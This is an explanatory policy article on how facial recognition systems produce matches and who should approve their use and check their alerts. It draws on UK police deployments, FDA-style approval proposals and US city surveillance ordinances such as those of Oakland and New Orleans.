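# Human Oversight of Facial Recognition: Who Approves a System Before Use and Who Checks Its Matches

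## How facial recognition produces a match and where people can check it

Facial recognition is a group of computer methods that estimate how alike two faces are. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it to screen passengers, shops use it to spot known thieves, and police use it to look for suspects. British police forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

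Facial recognition software produces a number, and people have to decide what to do with it. Proposals for governing the technology usually call for people to approve a system before it is used and to check the matches it reports. In practice, lawmakers permit a kind of use, regulators certify a system, officials or judges authorise a single deployment or search, and reviewers judge a single match. Each group can catch some mistakes but not others, mostly because of how the software produces a match.

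### From the camera to the stop

When a woman walks past a police van with a camera on its roof, software finds her face in the video and extracts its features. The software then turns the features into a numerical template and compares it with others to get a similarity score, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, explains that each supplier's templates are specific to its software, so a force that changes its algorithm has to generate every template again from the original photographs.

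The software compares the woman's template with those on a watchlist, the wanted people the police have chosen for that deployment. The police have also chosen a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. If no comparison scores above it, the software deletes her data at once. If one does, the software alerts the police and shows them her image from the street next to the image from the watchlist.

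An operator then assesses the alert and passes it to a nearby engagement officer, who makes the final decision whether to approach her. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) sets out this sequence. Both should allow for glare, rain, a hat or a lowered head, any of which can spoil a comparison. They have little time, because she is still walking. If the officer stops her, a conversation or a document may show that she is somebody else. Arrest is a further decision and needs legal grounds other than the score.

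A similarity score of 0.64 is a position on one algorithm's scale, not a 64% chance that the two images show the same person. Another supplier's 0.64 may be a much stricter or much looser standard.

### Verification, identification and the three police uses

Verification compares a face with one stored image, such as when a security checkpoint checks a worker against their enrolment photograph. Identification searches for a face among many stored images. Either can produce a false positive, which is a reported match between images of two different people. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, note that identification needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false positives.

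An error rate that sounds negligible for one comparison can be unworkable for a search. An algorithm that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is accurate enough for a checkpoint that compares each worker with one photograph. Edakoth and colleagues say modern software has an even lower error rate on images of the quality governments typically use, while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. But a police force might use the one-in-a-million algorithm to compare every passer-by with a watchlist of 18,500 people, roughly the size of the list London's Metropolitan Police used in autumn 2026. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a stranger matched at least one entry would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^18,500, or about 1.8%. A crowd of 60,000 would set off about 1,100 false alerts. To reduce these to six, the force would need an error rate of about one in 185 million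 comparisons. Real comparisons are not independent, and the College of Policing advises that the size of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts less than the number of people scanned.

The UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes three forms of police facial recognition search. One is live facial recognition, as in the case of the woman and the van. According to POST, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had used it by March 2026.

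Retrospective facial recognition starts from an image recorded during an event, typically by a security camera or a phone, and searches for a match afterwards. Police forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial images. The software returns a list of the most similar images, and an operator checks them and passes any match to the investigating officers. The operator can take longer than in live use, where the person may walk away, but the image is often worse. If the software returns the nearest faces whatever their scores, the list fills up even when the person in the recording is not in the database. According to POST, retrospective software played some part in the wrongful arrest of a man in January 2026.

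With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer in the street photographs someone with a mobile app and searches for a match among police images of previously arrested people. The main purpose is to identify a person who cannot or will not give a name. Technically, this is a search among many people and carries the risks of that kind of search, though it may look like verification because the officer has one person in front of them and perhaps a name in mind.

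### What the threshold trades away

Two images of the same person usually score higher than images of two different people, but the ranges overlap. A blurred picture of the right woman can score below a sharp picture of her lookalike, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, and raising it produces more missed matches, in which a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert.

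The setting can greatly affect how good a system appears. *Getting the Balance Right with Facial Recognition*, a 2020 commentary by Olivia Shen for CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare 120 images of Californian lawmakers with a database of mugshots, and got 26 false matches. It had left the software at its default setting of 80%, whereas Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Shen blamed human error rather than bad technology. That seems fair but incomplete, because Shen also conceded that nobody could be sure police departments were using the higher setting, which is a reason to ask who chooses it and who checks the choice.

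Police in England and Wales choose their own threshold and algorithm. No law prescribes either, as Liberty Investigates reported in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. The College of Policing advises that most scenarios should produce no more than one false alert per 1,000 people scanned, and warns forces and suppliers against raising the detection rate so far that officers cannot manage the false alerts. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts, but those that remain are the closest lookalikes, and Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

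### An invented example: 60,000 faces

In an example with invented figures, a camera scans 60,000 people, 30 of whom are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everybody else. That gives 27 true alerts and about 6 false ones, so 82% of the alerts are right.

Suppose the same camera, with the same settings, is moved to a place where only 3 of the 60,000 people are on the watchlist. The system works as well as before, producing on average 2.7 true alerts and still about 6 false ones, but an officer who trusted every alert would now be right only 31% of the time.

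In general, if N people pass, W of them are on the watchlist, the system detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alerts that are right = (W × d) / (W × d + (N − W) × f)

When fewer wanted people are in the crowd, the number of correct alerts falls but the number of false alerts hardly changes, so a smaller share of alerts are correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Because of it, nobody can tell how far to trust an alert from the software's accuracy alone. The table gives a few more invented examples, each with a crowd of 60,000 people.

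| Wanted people in the crowd | Share detected | False alerts among the rest | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 6 | 82% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 6 | 31% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 80% | 1 in 50,000 | 24 | 1.2 | 95% | 6 |
| 30 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 60 | 31% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 in 250,000 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 92% | 0.3 |

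In the third row, the force has raised the threshold, so nearly all alerts are correct but the system misses twice as many wanted people. In the fourth row, the false alert rate is at the College of Policing's ceiling of one in 1,000, and most alerts are wrong even when 30 wanted people are present.

The last row is closest to what London's police report. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or fewer than one in 250,000. Earlier testing by the National Physical Laboratory had suggested a much higher rate of about one false alert per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.6, according to Biometric Update's 2024 article *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The force now uses a threshold of 0.64, which probably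 explains part of the difference.

One real deployment scanned a crowd close in size to the invented one. On 31 August 2026, a camera on Kensington Park Road in west London scanned an estimated 59,184 faces against a watchlist of 18,681. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 43 alerts. Officers confirmed 42 as true, classed the other as true without confirming it, and recorded none as false. Officers must still decide what to do after a correct match, and here they made 26 arrests and took no action in 15 cases.

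By the force's own figures, then, the base-rate effect has done little harm in busy parts of London. But when an operator rejects an alert on sight, the force records it as false without establishing who the passer-by was, so the figures depend partly on the judgement of the reviewers they might be used to assess. The force's list also doesn't include missed matches, so nobody knows how many wanted people walked down Kensington Park Road that day without an alert. To estimate how often the system misses people, police have to put their own staff on a test watchlist, send them past the camera and count how often it picks them out.

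### Who decides what, and on what information

Lawmakers decide whether the police, or anyone else, may use a kind of facial recognition, and for which purposes. They decide in advance for all cases, using general evidence about crime, privacy and public opinion, and never see an alert. Britain has largely gone without this step. POST notes that no primary legislation deals specifically with facial recognition, so forces rely on common law, general statutes and their own policies. In its 2025 consultation, the Home Office argued that Parliament, ministers, independent oversight bodies and the police should share the decisions. In November 2026, the government promised a statutory framework in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). One planned rule, which concerns W in the invented example, would allow the technology only when officers believe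 that wanted people could be in the area.

A regulator has the narrower task of deciding whether a given system performs well enough to use. The evidence comes from tests on images of people whose identities the testers already know, and it should cover differences in error between groups as well as the overall rates. The College of Policing considers the large published trials by the US standards agency NIST a good starting point, but tells forces that they must still work out how the results apply to the algorithm they have deployed. A regulator can use such tests to estimate d and f roughly, but not to learn how many wanted people will pass a particular camera. The watchdog that the government plans could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

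The authorising official chooses the place, day and watchlist. For live use in England and Wales, this is normally a police superintendent, who must record the decision in writing. In an emergency an inspector may authorise use, but a superintendent must then confirm or stop it. Other systems of oversight would give the decision to a judge or an independent body. Whoever decides can use local intelligence that legislatures and testing laboratories don't have, such as who is wanted, for what, and whether they are likely to turn up. The official cannot know in advance which passers-by will set off an alert.

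Only the match reviewer, who judges whether a proposed match is right, examines a particular person's face. This decision comes last and may take seconds. The reviewer has two images and perhaps a view of the person, and can prevent a wrongful stop that nobody earlier in the process could have foreseen. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and arrested none, BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But a reviewer sees only the alerts, so they can't catch matches the system missed, and they aren't asked whether the camera should be there.

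A trial on London's railways shows why checking matches is a separate task from deciding whether and where to use the system. British Transport Police (2026) planned a watchlist of people who had already offended on the rail network. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A regulator looking at false positives would have had almost nothing to object to, and reviewers had only one wrong match to catch. But the low number of errors doesn't show whether the deployments were worthwhile, and more careful review could not have produced an arrest. Their value depended on whether the people on the list would pass those cameras, and on what else the money could have bought. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173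 arrests in about six months, according to the Home Office, though another force ran them and arrests are not the only possible benefit. Even if the railway police had chosen stations where a wanted person came through every hour, an officer would still have had to check whether the passenger flagged by the system was the person in the picture.

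## The argument for approval before widespread use

Scientific American's 2020 editorial *Facial-Recognition Technology Needs More Regulation* called for two safeguards in the United States. A government task force would independently review every facial recognition program and approve only those that were highly accurate and fair to all demographic groups. A person would also have to check an approved program's output before anyone acted on it. The second safeguard is needed alongside the first because an approved program will still make some mistakes, and no task force can know in advance which people the program will confuse with each other.

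Few people object to the human check. Requiring approval first is more contentious, since police forces don't usually need a licence for new software, and anyone they wrong can complain or sue. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Errors and misuse of facial recognition can do serious harm.
2. Remedies after the event come too late or never, partly because people do not know that a system scanned them.
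3. Approvers can judge the main risks in advance.
4. Police forces and other users will obey a refusal or a condition.

If all four claims are true, it is better to decide before a system spreads than to repair the damage afterwards. Each is open to a serious objection.

### Errors and misuse can do serious harm

In February 2024 London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, because their live system mistook him for a man on the watchlist. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*, officers held him for almost 30 minutes while he showed them several identity documents, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Wrong matches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States, and the researcher Clare Garvie warned that they could also lead to deaths (quoted in Selinger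 and Hartzog, 2020, *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*). An officer whose body camera wrongly identifies someone as a dangerous suspect may have an instant to decide whether to draw a gun.

Misuse of facial recognition can do harm even when the system makes no errors. Hungary has passed a law that lets police use live facial recognition to identify people at LGBT events, which Big Brother Watch considers a breach of the EU's AI Act. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020), submitted to the US Congress, describes how IBM used New York surveillance footage to train software that sorted people by skin tone, so that police could search by ethnicity.

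A supporter of police use could reply that errors are now rare. The Metropolitan Police's recent figures show very few false alerts. Older figures were much worse. Scientific American cited a review that found London's system right about suspects only 19% of the time, and Whittaker cited an average error rate of 96% over eight London trials. Both figures are percentages of alerts rather than of faces scanned. Police officers also mistake people for suspects without using software.

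But the London figures come from one force, which uses a strict threshold that no law requires. Another force, or a shop, may do much worse. A lower error rate also doesn't stop people from misusing correct matches, so for the best-run police systems, the premise now depends more on the risk of misuse than on the risk of error.

### Remedies come too late or never

Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues pointed out in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (2020) that people cannot contest a decision if they do not know that facial recognition contributed to it. Whittaker gave an example from Florida, where police used facial recognition to identify Willie Allen Lynch as a suspect from a phone picture. The software returned the match with very low confidence. At his trial, the defence did not learn about the low confidence or even that police had used facial recognition.

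Even a successful complaint may change little. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled that police could not keep innocent people's custody photographs indefinitely. According to Big Brother Watch, forces left it to individuals to ask for deletion, and hundreds of thousands of the photographs remain in the Police National Database, where facial recognition searches can return them. The group also complained in 2022 about Facewatch, a company that supplies live facial recognition to shops. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the company's policies had broken the law, but gave advice and imposed no penalty. Shoppers have continued to report being wrongly accused.

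The law sometimes works after a system is already in use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Spain's data protection regulator fined a supermarket chain €2.52 million for its facial recognition system. Thompson knew at once what had happened to him and took the Metropolitan Police to court, but lost. One could conclude that Britain needs a bolder regulator rather than a new approval stage.

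Still, the Court of Appeal ruled four years after British police began public trials, and its judgment concerned one force. The premise is also stronger for retrospective searches than for live cameras. Someone stopped by an officer in the street knows about it, but a man whose old custody photograph appears on a candidate list may never find out, even if a detective spends a week looking into his movements.

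### Approvers can judge the main risks in advance

Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted a new US federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The new office would be independent of industry but have enough expertise to judge the products. Manufacturers' fees could pay for part of its work.

The four researchers proposed that each manufacturer specify an intended use: whom the system should recognise, who may operate it, where, in what light and weather, with what image quality, and to support which decisions. The manufacturer would also list prohibited uses. The system would not have to work on everyone in all conditions. No drug could meet that standard, and even aspirin comes with warnings for people with stomach ulcers. The rest of the scheme follows the stages a drug or device goes through.

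| Medicines and medical devices | Facial recognition under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Risk classes, from tongue depressors to pacemakers | Low risk: sorting personal photographs. Medium: unlocking a phone. High: searching for a suspect in a felony database |
| A label that says what a drug is for and who should not take it | A statement of intended use and prohibited uses |
| Evidence that the manufacturer submits before sale | Tests suited to the risk and the intended use, which a panel of experts examines |
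| A doctor's prescription for one patient | A separate decision on one deployment, such as a particular shop |
| Reports of side effects, and recalls | Compulsory statistics on known errors and harms, and recalls |

A general public test might be enough for a low-risk product. The maker of a high-risk product would have to show that it was reliable under real conditions. Police body cameras with facial recognition might need approval as a product, then approval from the affected communities in each region, and finally a certificate for every officer who used one.

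The researchers also assessed a milder example, a pharmacy kiosk that photographs volunteers and looks for signs of an overactive thyroid. If the software finds a high risk, it emails the person's doctor. They provisionally rated the kiosk as medium risk. They listed the danger that a wrong result could sway the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis, so they did not assume that an expert would always correct the software's errors.

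Learned-Miller and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that approvers can't predict from standard tests alone how a system will perform, and concluded that "good performance on a benchmark is not a green light". In results from NIST, some systems confused two randomly chosen people less than once in 10,000 trials, but more than 30 times in 10,000 when the two were of the same sex and age and from the same country. People in a neighbourhood or workplace may be more like the second group. Developers can also tune their software to a familiar test without improving it elsewhere.

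Their remedy was to judge a system only for its intended use, which gives approvers less to assess and is reasonable where the worry is error. A laboratory could test whether a system works for that use, but whether the use is acceptable is a political judgement that no test can settle. When the British government announced its plans for a watchdog in November 2026, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asked in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who would determine both the "efficacy and acceptability" of each application.

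Another difficulty is that some of the evidence approvers need comes only from use. Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argued in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that bans and moratoria prevent anyone from collecting it. Gikay pointed out that British police had gained years of experience, and two independent audits of their systems' fairness, because nobody had stopped them from using the technology.

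Medical regulators have faced this difficulty too, and the FDA lets manufacturers study a new device on real patients before approval, with oversight by an ethics board and stricter reporting. A police force could run a small trial on similar terms, provided that it published its missed matches as well as its arrests. The permit would need a firm end date, because Big Brother Watch says that police tend to keep what they introduce as a pilot. Its example is the fixed cameras in Croydon, which the Metropolitan Police introduced as a trial and appeared set to keep.

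### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Unlike a tablet, which contains the same drug in every pharmacy, one facial recognition algorithm can be used to unlock phones, sort holiday pictures and search for murderers. Learned-Miller and colleagues therefore proposed regulating the finished application rather than the algorithm inside it. But a police application keeps changing, because the force chooses the threshold, the watchlist and the place, and the supplier updates the software. Even moving an unchanged camera to a place with fewer wanted people lowers the share of alerts that are correct. An approver could fix a minimum threshold and require new tests after each update, but somebody else would still have to judge each deployment.

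Results also depend on the operator. Selinger and Hartzog mention police who had no photograph of a suspect, so they searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because the suspect was said to look like him. A test on genuine photographs does not show how the software will perform on a lookalike. Doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes that the regulator never approved, but they have years of training and can lose their licences. Learned-Miller and colleagues suggested training operators and passing a law against using a system for anything other than its intended purpose.

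The comparison is weakest at the patient. Someone who takes a drug normally agrees to it, hopes to benefit and notices if it makes them ill. A passer-by has not agreed to a scan, may gain nothing from it directly, and can't report a harm they don't know about. A doctor prescribes in the patient's interest, but a police superintendent who authorises a deployment is not acting for the people it will scan. The thyroid kiosk avoids all these difficulties because its users volunteer.

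Risk classes and statements of intended use carry over well from FDA regulation to facial recognition. Monitoring does not, because the FDA can draw on reports from patients and hospitals, while a facial recognition regulator would rely largely on records kept by the users it monitors. It would need the power to inspect those records and run its own tests.

A new office could also avoid a mistake from medical regulation. Learned-Miller and colleagues noted that researchers had developed asthma drugs for children mainly by studying white patients, and the drugs may suit African American children less well. They wanted the office to examine risks for different groups from the start, including risks from how people use a system.

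### Users will obey a refusal or a condition

Requiring approval does little if police forces can ignore the decision, and Big Brother Watch's submission gives several reasons to worry that they might. Greater Manchester Police secretly ran live facial recognition at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, for six months in 2018. Since at least 2019, British forces have secretly searched the passport database, which holds the faces of 46 million people. In three months, Metropolitan Police computers accessed PimEyes, a public search engine for faces, 2,337 times, and the force did not require officers to keep official records of these searches.

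These forces did not need anyone's approval, so none of them defied a refusal. The custody photographs are a closer parallel, because a court had already told the police they were breaking the law. Forces largely failed to implement that High Court ruling for over a decade, and they might do the same with a regulator's conditions.

One advantage of prior approval is that it makes a breach easier to prove. At present, a critic has to persuade a court that a deployment was disproportionate, and reasonable people disagree about that. If the law required approval, the critic would only have to show that the police force had none. An approval office could also act against suppliers, who would lose their market if they sold an unapproved product. Conditions on approval are harder to enforce than outright refusals, because an inspector has to find out how a force used a system as well as whether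 it had one.

The effect of an approval rule depends heavily on who enforces it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has asked whether Britain's planned watchdog will have enough resources, and how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses. The Scientific American editorial complained that local bans on government use in the United States had done little to stop companies from adopting facial recognition. A rule that covers only the police might leave private companies free to run the same cameras in shopping centres.

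### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Facial recognition that never made a mistake would prevent some harms but not others. Thompson would have walked past the camera undisturbed, and nobody would have to fear a false alert on an officer's body camera. But the Hungarian police would identify marchers more efficiently. A shop would also still identify the 62-year-old woman whom Home Bargains put on a watchlist after wrongly accusing her of stealing painkillers worth 39p, because the match would be correct even though the accusation was false.

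Testing a system before use can address objections to its inaccuracy but not to surveillance, and a good result may make surveillance worse. Selinger and Hartzog argued that accurate software could be more dangerous because those in power would want to use it more often. They quoted Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, as saying that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database. Scientific American's editors also thought that a perfectly fair and accurate program would threaten privacy, because it could be used to watch a whole population all the time. Their task force and human check would not prevent that, so they also called for broader privacy laws.

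Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, want a permanent ban on facial recognition. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they compared the technology to the Trojan horse, a gift that people should leave outside the city. They see faces as different from fingerprints because a camera can capture faces from a distance and in bulk, hiding one's face looks suspicious, and governments already hold huge collections of named photographs. They reported that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but had only 145 million fingerprint records.

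The argument for a total ban also needs a reason to reject harmless uses. *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, by Hartzog and a co-author, argues that facial recognition removes the obscurity people have long had in public, where most strangers cannot tell who they are, and that pleasant uses accustom people to the loss. American law gives little protection to what people show in public, so it does not stop the technology from spreading to further uses. Hartzog and the co-author therefore consider mass surveillance nearly inevitable without a ban.

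Approval could speed up this process. Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, warned of "checkbox certification", in which a vendor passes a narrow test and then presents its product as safe and fair for any purpose. Something similar may have happened in Britain, where the National Physical Laboratory tested one algorithm for two police forces. According to Big Brother Watch, the Home Office and all ten forces then using live facial recognition relied on the results to defend the technology, although some forces used different software.

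The danger is real, but a system can gain legitimacy without formal approval. British police nearly doubled the number of faces they scanned in a year without any statute that mentioned facial recognition. An approval that names the software version, the setting and the purpose is less useful for promoting a system than a general claim that experts have tested it. Whittaker's criticism is hard to answer, however, if the approver never refuses an application.

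The prediction of inevitable surveillance is harder to assess. Facial recognition has spread in Britain from occasional trials to fixed cameras, but the rules there did not require independent approval, so this is weak evidence about what approval would achieve. Hungary's example is more troubling for both sides, because a ban depends on obedience just as approval does. If Big Brother Watch is right, the Hungarian government passed its law despite a binding European prohibition. Still, an inspector can detect a forbidden camera more easily than a permitted camera with the wrong watchlist.

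Other campaigners would ban some uses and restrict the rest. Big Brother Watch wants Britain to prohibit live facial recognition, or at least to adopt the limits in the EU's AI Act. The group would allow police to search recorded images for suspects in sexual, violent, terrorist and burglary cases, using databases of known offenders. Privacy International's *Response to the UK Home Office consultation on facial recognition technology* proposes prohibiting live and operator-initiated use, and any use at protests, among other things. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying the EU's safeguards, which it calls vague at best and easy to circumvent in many situations.

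### A pause, separate rules for each use, or existing law

A moratorium stops use until rules exist. Whittaker wanted one for sensitive settings, in government and business, until researchers had fully studied the risks and lawmakers had passed rules that put the most affected communities first. Statewatch made a similar demand of the Home Office in 2026. Soon after San Francisco banned its agencies from using the technology in 2019, Brookings' *What are the proper limits on police use of facial recognition?* accepted a pause if the city used the time to develop safeguards. It argued that a permanent ban went too far, citing a murder suspect whom police identified with facial recognition after he refused to give his name.

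A pause suits people who think approvers could judge the risks but do not yet have the means, but ending one can be difficult. Learned-Miller and colleagues noted that many American bans last between one and five years, and asked whether each government would then have to assemble the necessary experts again. If a pause instead depends on a condition, such as Whittaker's that the risks be fully studied, the condition may never be met, and the pause would become a permanent ban that nobody had voted for.

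Approval rules can differ by kind of use. In a commentary for CSIS, Shen treated verification with good photographs as relatively safe and urged more caution about live cameras in crowds. Brookings proposed limiting police to searches after the event, for serious crimes only, perhaps with a judge's permission each time. Gikay proposed general rules in an Act of Parliament, detailed rules for each use in secondary legislation, and independent permission for deployments that need closer scrutiny. These proposals fit the evidence better than a single verdict on facial recognition, because the harm from a wrong match and the chance that anyone will notice it vary widely between uses. However, they leave more room to dispute the boundaries between uses, and Hartzog would expect every dispute to end in a little more surveillance.

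The remaining option is to rely on existing law. In 2021 the British government rejected a moratorium on live facial recognition because it considered its legal framework strong, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use and says data protection law must remain central. General law has the advantage of covering new technologies before Parliament legislates for them specifically.

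The government no longer thinks existing law is enough. In 2025 the Home Office maintained that police had a legal basis for facial recognition, but admitted that the rules gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence for much wider use. A Croydon resident who wanted to understand the rules for the cameras on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and local policies and assessments. Existing law could still be useful alongside a new statute. For example, data protection law could govern how long a force keeps an image, while a new statute governed whether the force could scan the street.

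### What delay costs

While a system awaits approval, police may fail to catch people it would have found. The Home Office credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. Retrospective searches led to 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. Gikay accused opponents of wanting to take effective tools away from the police, and predicted that those who failed to get a ban would demand so much red tape that the technology would become useless. Gikay added that campaigners had also opposed CCTV, which most people now consider indispensable. Hartzog could cite the same history as an example of how people get used to being watched.

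The number of arrests made using facial recognition is an upper limit on how many a delay would prevent, because police would have found some of the suspects anyway. London's 962 arrests amount to about 80 a month. If, for illustration, police would have caught half of these people by other means, a six-month delay would mean about 240 fewer arrests, but nobody knows the true share. Big Brother Watch points out that forces are not required to try other methods, such as visiting a suspect's home, before putting the person on a watchlist.

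Claims about crime rates are weaker. The Home Office said that overall crime fell by 10.5% in the part of Croydon with fixed cameras, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Both figures compare the area only with itself a year earlier. Without a comparison to similar places that had no cameras, they can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to facial recognition.

Even so, 240 arrests would matter, especially to the victims of the people still at large, so an approval process should not waste time. The FDA has a faster route for urgently needed drugs. An approver of facial recognition could let existing deployments continue on provisional terms while it examined them, and make only new uses wait. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner expects facial recognition to spread to drones and officers' body-worn cameras. Delaying those uses would do less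 harm, because police do not yet depend on them to find people.

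## Approval by parliaments and city councils

At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaching civil orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office, and the other 79 were apparently free to be there. In a democracy, a parliament or city council is the most natural body to decide the political question of whether police should use cameras to look for people who aren't wanted for anything.

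### Questions that no test can settle

Elected bodies can choose the purposes for which police may use facial recognition, such as finding murder suspects but not listing the people at a demonstration. They can also decide how serious an offence must be before police scan a crowd for the offender. On Kensington Park Road, police made one arrest for about every 2,300 faces they scanned. Experts can calculate that rate, but whether it is acceptable is a value judgement that research cannot settle. A resident might accept scanning that many faces to catch a rapist but not to catch a shoplifter.

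The civil liberties group Liberty, in its response to the Home Office, asked for legislation to contain a limited list of legitimate purposes, with the strongest justification for the most intrusive uses. How much such a list restricts police depends heavily on its wording. In 2025 a police legal official in New Orleans drafted a rule that would have let officers search for missing people, suspects in violent crimes and wanted persons, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. If "wanted" means anyone with an outstanding warrant, the rule could cover somebody who missed a court date over a traffic ticket, and the mention of violent crime would restrict very little.

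Deciding who may be on a watchlist is separate from deciding which crimes justify a search. Police might add witnesses, offenders under supervision or a suspect's friends. Being on the list affects a person much more than being scanned, because police may stop a listed person at every deployment.

Lawmakers can decide which databases the police may use for retrospective searches. Passport photographs are well lit and face the camera, which makes them useful for matching, but people supplied them in order to travel, and most of those people have never been suspects. Gikay proposed that police should need permission to search databases from outside law enforcement, with stricter requirements for riskier searches. That would control individual searches, but somebody must first decide whether the police should be able to search passport photographs at all.

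Elected bodies are suited to these questions because voters can remove their members and they normally have to debate in public. But they are not reliably fair, because most voters never expect to be on a watchlist, so a majority may give away other people's freedom too easily. For example, Hungary's parliament passed the law that lets police identify people at LGBT events.

### How a city approves surveillance

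Some American cities have a detailed procedure for deciding whether to approve surveillance technology. The ACLU has promoted a model law for this since 2016, and Oakland, California, adopted a strict version in 2018. Oakland banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, so its procedure now applies to other surveillance equipment, but a city considering facial recognition could follow the same steps.

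If the Oakland police want a new kind of drone, they first write an impact report, which must explain what the drones do, where the police would fly them, what they cost and how they might affect civil liberties. The report must also discuss alternatives and any known failures elsewhere. The police also draft a use policy, which sets out the permitted uses, who may see the recordings and how long the police may keep them. The policy probably matters more in the long run, because it still binds the police after the vote.

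A privacy commission of Oakland residents then examines both documents at a public meeting. It can recommend that the council accept, change or reject the proposal. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the police can go to the council without one.

The council votes in public. To approve the drones, it has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The last requirement is unusually demanding because a police department can nearly always show that a tool would be useful without looking seriously at the alternatives.

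Every year after that, the police report on how they used the drones, who they shared the data with, what complaints they received and what the programme cost. They also have to give evidence of whether it worked. The council then weighs the benefits and drawbacks again, and can order changes or end the programme.

An expiry date is a stronger check than an annual review that lets permission continue by default, because the programme ends if the council is too busy to renew it. The extra meetings seem worthwhile for facial recognition, since suppliers update the software and police move the cameras after approval.

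This process relies heavily on the police, who write both the impact report on equipment they want and the later annual report on it. The privacy commission helps, since its members have more time than councillors to read a long policy. Oakland residents can also sue to enforce the ordinance, but they would first have to discover a breach.

Nobody seems to have published a national count of how often councils refuse or amend such requests, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. A council that approved 48 of 50 requests might be approving them with little scrutiny, but the police might also have dropped their worst proposals because they expected to lose, or rewritten a policy after the commission criticized it. A better study would compare the first draft of each policy with the version the council approved, and would include the proposals that police withdrew.

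### New Orleans: live alerts outside the rules

Police can bypass a city council. In New Orleans, they used facial recognition for years before the city allowed it in 2022, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council then allowed only searches of still images after an incident. The police had to send each image to a state intelligence centre and report to the council, according to Biometric Update.

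Meanwhile Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, was building its own system. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes how it equipped the city with more than 200 facial recognition cameras at businesses and homes. The magazine Bolts reported that the organisation also kept the database of suspects and monitored the footage from an office on a university campus. When a camera found a possible match, the system sent an alert to officers' phones.

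The police relied on these alerts for two years, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). The city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the newspaper published its investigation.

The Post wrote that the practice might violate the city's rules. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition from a third party. She seems to be right, since a live alert is neither a still image nor a search after an incident. Project NOLA's director, Bryan Lagarde, said he had been open about the technology from the start. He may be right that people could have known about the cameras, but the council had asfor reports from the police, and a non-profit's openness does not replace them.

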